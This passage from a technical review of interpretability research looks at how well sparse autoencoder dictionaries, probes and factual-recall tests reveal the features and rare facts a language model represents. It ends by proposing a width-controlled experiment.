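To see which concepts had their own features, Templeton and colleagues gave the model short phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. They had the model describe what those features respond to, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. They compared the results with word frequencies for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts from each category.

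Common concepts almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

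If a dictionary held the n most common words, the rarest of them could make up at most 1/n of the text, because the frequencies of all words add up to 1. This limit is on the same scale as the observed thresholds, so the pattern is roughly what we would expect if the dictionary filled its slots in order of frequency, regardless of which features the network represents. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text similar to the model's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other, and they consider it unclear which rarity matters. One could separate the two by training another dictionary on text that mentions the missing concepts more often. If features for those concepts then appeared, the network must have represented them already.

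Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model contains many more features than they found, probably by orders of magnitude. A shortage of slots can't fully explain the missing features, because about 22 million of this dictionary's slots were dead. Training may have failed to put them to use, much as it left some features stuck at zero in toy autoencoders.

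The model's weights contain the names of boroughs for which the dictionary has no feature, but the middle layer may not have a separate direction for each borough. The model might form such a direction in another layer or specify a borough by combining broader features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

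Artificial activations provide stronger evidence that dictionaries miss features, because researchers put every feature there themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most frequent feature was active on about one input in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 slots and the correct average number of active features.

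All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. Explained variance was a poor measure of how many features were recovered because the features differed in frequency. The most frequent 8% accounted for about 55% of all activity and the rarest half for less than 1%, so a dictionary could miss the rarest half and still reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. When every feature was equally frequent, the best type recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

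### Splitting and absorption

The twelve million live features may not all be separate features of the network, because a larger dictionary can divide one feature into several, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had features for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one, so some of the growth came from new concepts.

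Splitting can reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but it can also be an artifact of the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on data with only two features, each a round cluster of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary with 1,000 slots had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two slots. They also review a study in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in those directions using about four of its own directions for each, which suggests that many of the original features were combinations of simpler ones.

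Absorption causes the opposite problem, in which a feature in the dictionary fails to respond to some of the inputs it should. Suppose one slot stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", with directions at right angles. If each has the value 1 on "short", the penalty is 2λ. A single slot whose direction combines the two reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which "starts with S" stays inactive on "short", although the network still encodes the first letter. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no such effect once they took the first-letter component out of the feature's direction. According to Shi and colleagues, average absorption rates in such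 dictionaries reached about 35%, and were higher in wider and sparser ones. The measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds set by hand.

A dictionary with too few slots can also merge correlated features into one. The network itself sometimes merges them, as the toy autoencoders did, so a merged feature may describe the network accurately even if the features are separate in the data.

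Shi and colleagues describe a method that divides a model's weights, instead of its activations, into components. In a four-layer language model, the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times the standard amount. For transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew with the size of the dictionary. This doesn't provide a better feature count, because a component of the weights differs from a feature in the activations, but it shows that a count need not grow with the number of components available.

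### Dictionaries from different random seeds

If a dictionary lists the network's own features, retraining the dictionary with a different random seed should give much the same list. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares pairs of dictionaries that differ only in their seed.

| Slots | Features with a match in the other dictionary | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
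| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matching features falls as the dictionaries grow, but their number keeps rising. Results are similar in other models, though studies use different matching rules. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match for dictionaries with only 15 slots and cites Paulo and Belrose's figure of about 30% for large ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 slots, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

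The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The unstable features also more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing a given number of stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Yet as a group, the unstable features occupied nearly the same subspace in every dictionary, and this subspace had fewer effective dimensions than the one for the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each training run represents the same subspace with different directions. In their synthetic data, where features were known to lie in such a subspace, dictionaries recovered the subspace but not the individual features. A feature that appears in only one of two dictionaries may therefore belong to a part of the network's code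 that both represent.

### Unexplained activation

Every dictionary also leaves part of the activations unexplained, which researchers call dark matter. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing. If the missing part consisted only of features without slots, larger dictionaries should eventually remove it. Shi and colleagues report a curve that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B:

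unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708·F^(−0.317).

The curve gives 31% for 16,384 slots and 22% for about a million. It never falls below 18.6%, no matter how many slots the dictionary has. That limit is an extrapolation, and it may not apply to other methods.

Some of the unexplained part probably comes from missing features. Some may come from dense activity that no sparse sum describes well, and some from the autoencoder itself. In the calculation above, for example, the penalty shrinks every active value by λ/2, even for a feature that has a slot and exactly the right direction. We therefore can't calculate the number of missing features from the unexplained share.

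Variance is also a poor measure of a component's effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split concept vectors into two parts, one of which held only about 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced this small part with another concept's, the new concept entered the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the larger part. A dictionary that explains most of the variance could therefore miss something the network relies on.

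### Random controls

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its features have recognizable meanings and whether editing them changes the output as expected. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary needs to learn its directions to do well on these measures. They trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values, or with each direction restricted to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Their summary compares these controls with fully trained dictionaries:

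| Test | Fully trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of features' verbal descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection of named concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A restricted dictionary can still learn a great deal, because training can shape its directions substantially. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to give it an overlap of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for targeted edits was about 0.6. But in some settings these dictionaries still detected named concepts about as well as trained ones, since some of their tens of thousands of slots will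 match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement of sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones on a stricter test by Makelov and colleagues, which allowed only a few edits to reproduce a specific change in GPT-2's behaviour.

Another control trains the dictionary normally, but on a network with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that these dictionaries also produce features with plausible descriptions. A recognizable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text that even a random network preserves, rather than anything the network learned.

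After these tests, we can still reasonably conclude that language models have more stable feature directions than dimensions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, features reappeared in 75% of the other dictionaries on average, so at least half of the 16,384 features, or about 8,000, reappeared in at least half of the other dictionaries. No GPT-2 model has more than 1,600 dimensions. Splitting may have inflated the number of features, but chance at initialization can't explain the agreement, because the dictionaries started from different random directions.

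Interventions also provide good evidence for some individual features. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on code for functions that add numbers. When they forced it to be active on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the answer 3 and explained that the function adds its inputs. But it is still unknown how many features there are in total or how many the network has dropped.

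### Probes for named properties

A probe can test for a particular property without a dictionary. Board games are useful here because the rules determine every property of the position. Shi and colleagues review a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) of networks trained on lists of chess moves. They scored how well single dictionary features identified properties of the board, with 1 as a perfect score, and compared the results with linear probes:

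| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 |
| Best dictionaries for the trained network | 0.48 |
| Dictionaries for a network with random weights | 0.11 |

The dictionaries found far more than random weights would provide, but they missed much of what a linear probe could read from the same activations. Because the probe could read it, we can be fairly sure that the network represents what the dictionaries missed. On 6 of 15 strategy-related properties, however, the probes also fell short of a high standard, and the dictionaries did worst on the same six. The network itself is more likely to represent those properties poorly.

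Probes also need controls. A probe on a network with random weights scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because castling rights depend partly on how many moves the players have made.

Comparisons across language models of different sizes are harder to interpret. The broad properties that Sarkar and Deka probed in their Pythia students, for example, are common, so we would expect them to be among the last features a narrow model drops. Rare features would give a better test, but researchers have to think of them first and then collect enough examples to train the probes. A feature active on one token in 10 million would appear only about 1,000 times in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

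Shi and colleagues, citing Gurnee and colleagues (2023), note that a probe on one layer can also miss a feature that the network represents elsewhere. When a small model fails a probe that a larger one passes, it may still represent the feature in a different layer. The two models usually also differ in depth and total parameter count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

### Rare facts

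Testing rare knowledge is easier with factual questions, which don't require finding a direction in the activations. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) and others showed that language models struggle with rare facts, and researchers usually attributed this to a lack of capacity. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall.

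The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, it was given the original passage up to the missing name or date and asked either to continue the passage or to answer a direct question. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable answers were correct in at least one of these tests. To check recall, the model was asked four questions without the passage and had to pass all four. Two had the original answer, and two reversed the question, asking for example which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

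Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor otherwise answered correctly fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them unless they could reason step by step before answering.

Calderon and colleagues used page views as a stand-in for how common a fact is. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most visited fifth of pages with its results on facts from the least visited fifth.

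| | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Multiplying the two rows gives overall recall of about 84% for the popular facts and 60% for the rare ones. If the model had stored the rare facts as often as the popular ones, but still recalled stored rare facts at the same rate as before, this 24-point gap would shrink by only about 3 points. Reasoning also improved recall of stored rare facts by 20 points, compared with 11 for popular ones. Most of the rare facts that seem to be missing from this model are therefore stored in its weights. In smaller models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the difference in storage between popular and rare facts is much larger.

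These results cover only facts that appear in Wikipedia, which are fairly prominent even when few people visit the page. A model could store 95% of them and still lack most of the obscure facts in its training data. Page views are also an imperfect measure of how often a fact occurs in that data.

### Why a missing fact may not be a width problem

A fact is usually a connection between features. To answer where Oasis played their first concert, a model needs to represent the band and the venue, and it needs weights that lead from one to the other. It could represent both and still lack the connection. Calderon and colleagues list limited model capacity and limited training data as possible reasons a model fails to store a fact, and neither is the same as limited width.

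As with the ANDs described earlier, a layer can represent far more rare features than its weights can specify connections for. A 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix has a million weights, which hold 8 million bits at 8 bits each. A fact whose answer is one of a million equally likely names takes about 20 bits to store, so the matrix could store at most about 400,000 such facts if they are unrelated. Adding more layers of the same width would let the network store more.

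A model can also lack a feature because of its training data. It can't learn a fact that never appears in the text, unless the fact follows from others. It may also fail to learn a fact that appears only a few times, just as the toy autoencoders began to represent a feature only after about ten occurrences. In either case, a model twice as wide would lack the same fact. The improvement across the Gemma 3 models doesn't separate the effects of width and data, because larger models have more parameters as well as wider layers.

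### The missing experiment

To find out how width affects which features a model represents, researchers would have to train models that differ only in width. They would then have to test, for each feature on a fixed list, whether it is decodable and whether the model uses it. No published study of language models seems to do all of this.

*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) partly addresses this question, using image classifiers instead of language models. It compares networks with 20 and 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Both reached 99.0% accuracy. In the wide layer, activations for 4s with a closed top formed a separate group, as did those for 7s with a crossbar. The narrow layer showed no such groups. These details don't affect the correct label, so the wide network kept information that the task didn't require.

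They then tested whether this extra information was useful. They trained networks of different widths to sort photographs into three broad classes, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer to distinguish the finer classes within each broad one. As width increased, accuracy on the broad classes hardly changed, but accuracy on the finer classes rose. In a similar experiment with shifted digits, they made the narrow networks deeper to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. The wider networks again did better on the new task.

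Gilboa and Gur-Ari's result is good evidence that a narrow layer can lose decodable information without losing accuracy on the original task. It doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues' finding that wider networks still relied on a single simple feature, because Shah and colleagues measured what the networks used, while Gilboa and Gur-Ari measured what a new classifier could read. A wider layer gives such a classifier more numbers to work with even when the layer's weights are random, so the ideal experiment would include untrained networks of every width. It would also edit the features and check the effect on the output.

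The distilled Pythia models had equal depth and different widths, but the wider models also had more parameters. To separate the two effects, researchers could train language models that differ only in the width of one layer through which all information must pass. The other layers would stay the same size, so the number of parameters would barely change. No residual connection could bypass the narrow layer, because the model could then carry features around it. Researchers could plant invented names in the training text at known frequencies, from common to very rare, and make each name determine a later word in the passage. They would then know how often each planted feature occurs and that predicting the later word requires it. For each name and width, they could train a probe on the narrow layer, edit the layer's activations along the probe's direction, and check how the edit affects the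 model's prediction of the later word.

| Probe finds the name | Model predicts the later word | Editing changes the prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The layer represents the feature, and the model uses it |
| Yes | No | No | The layer carries the feature, but later layers don't use it |
| No | Yes | Not testable with this probe | The layer encodes the feature in a form the probe can't read |
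| No | No | Not testable with this probe | The network dropped the feature or never learned it |

For names in the last row, the researchers could change one condition at a time. If widening the narrow layer without changing the training text brings a name back, the layer was too narrow. If the name returns only when it appears more often in the text, the model had too few examples. If it returns only when the other layers have more parameters, the model had too little capacity to learn the connection.
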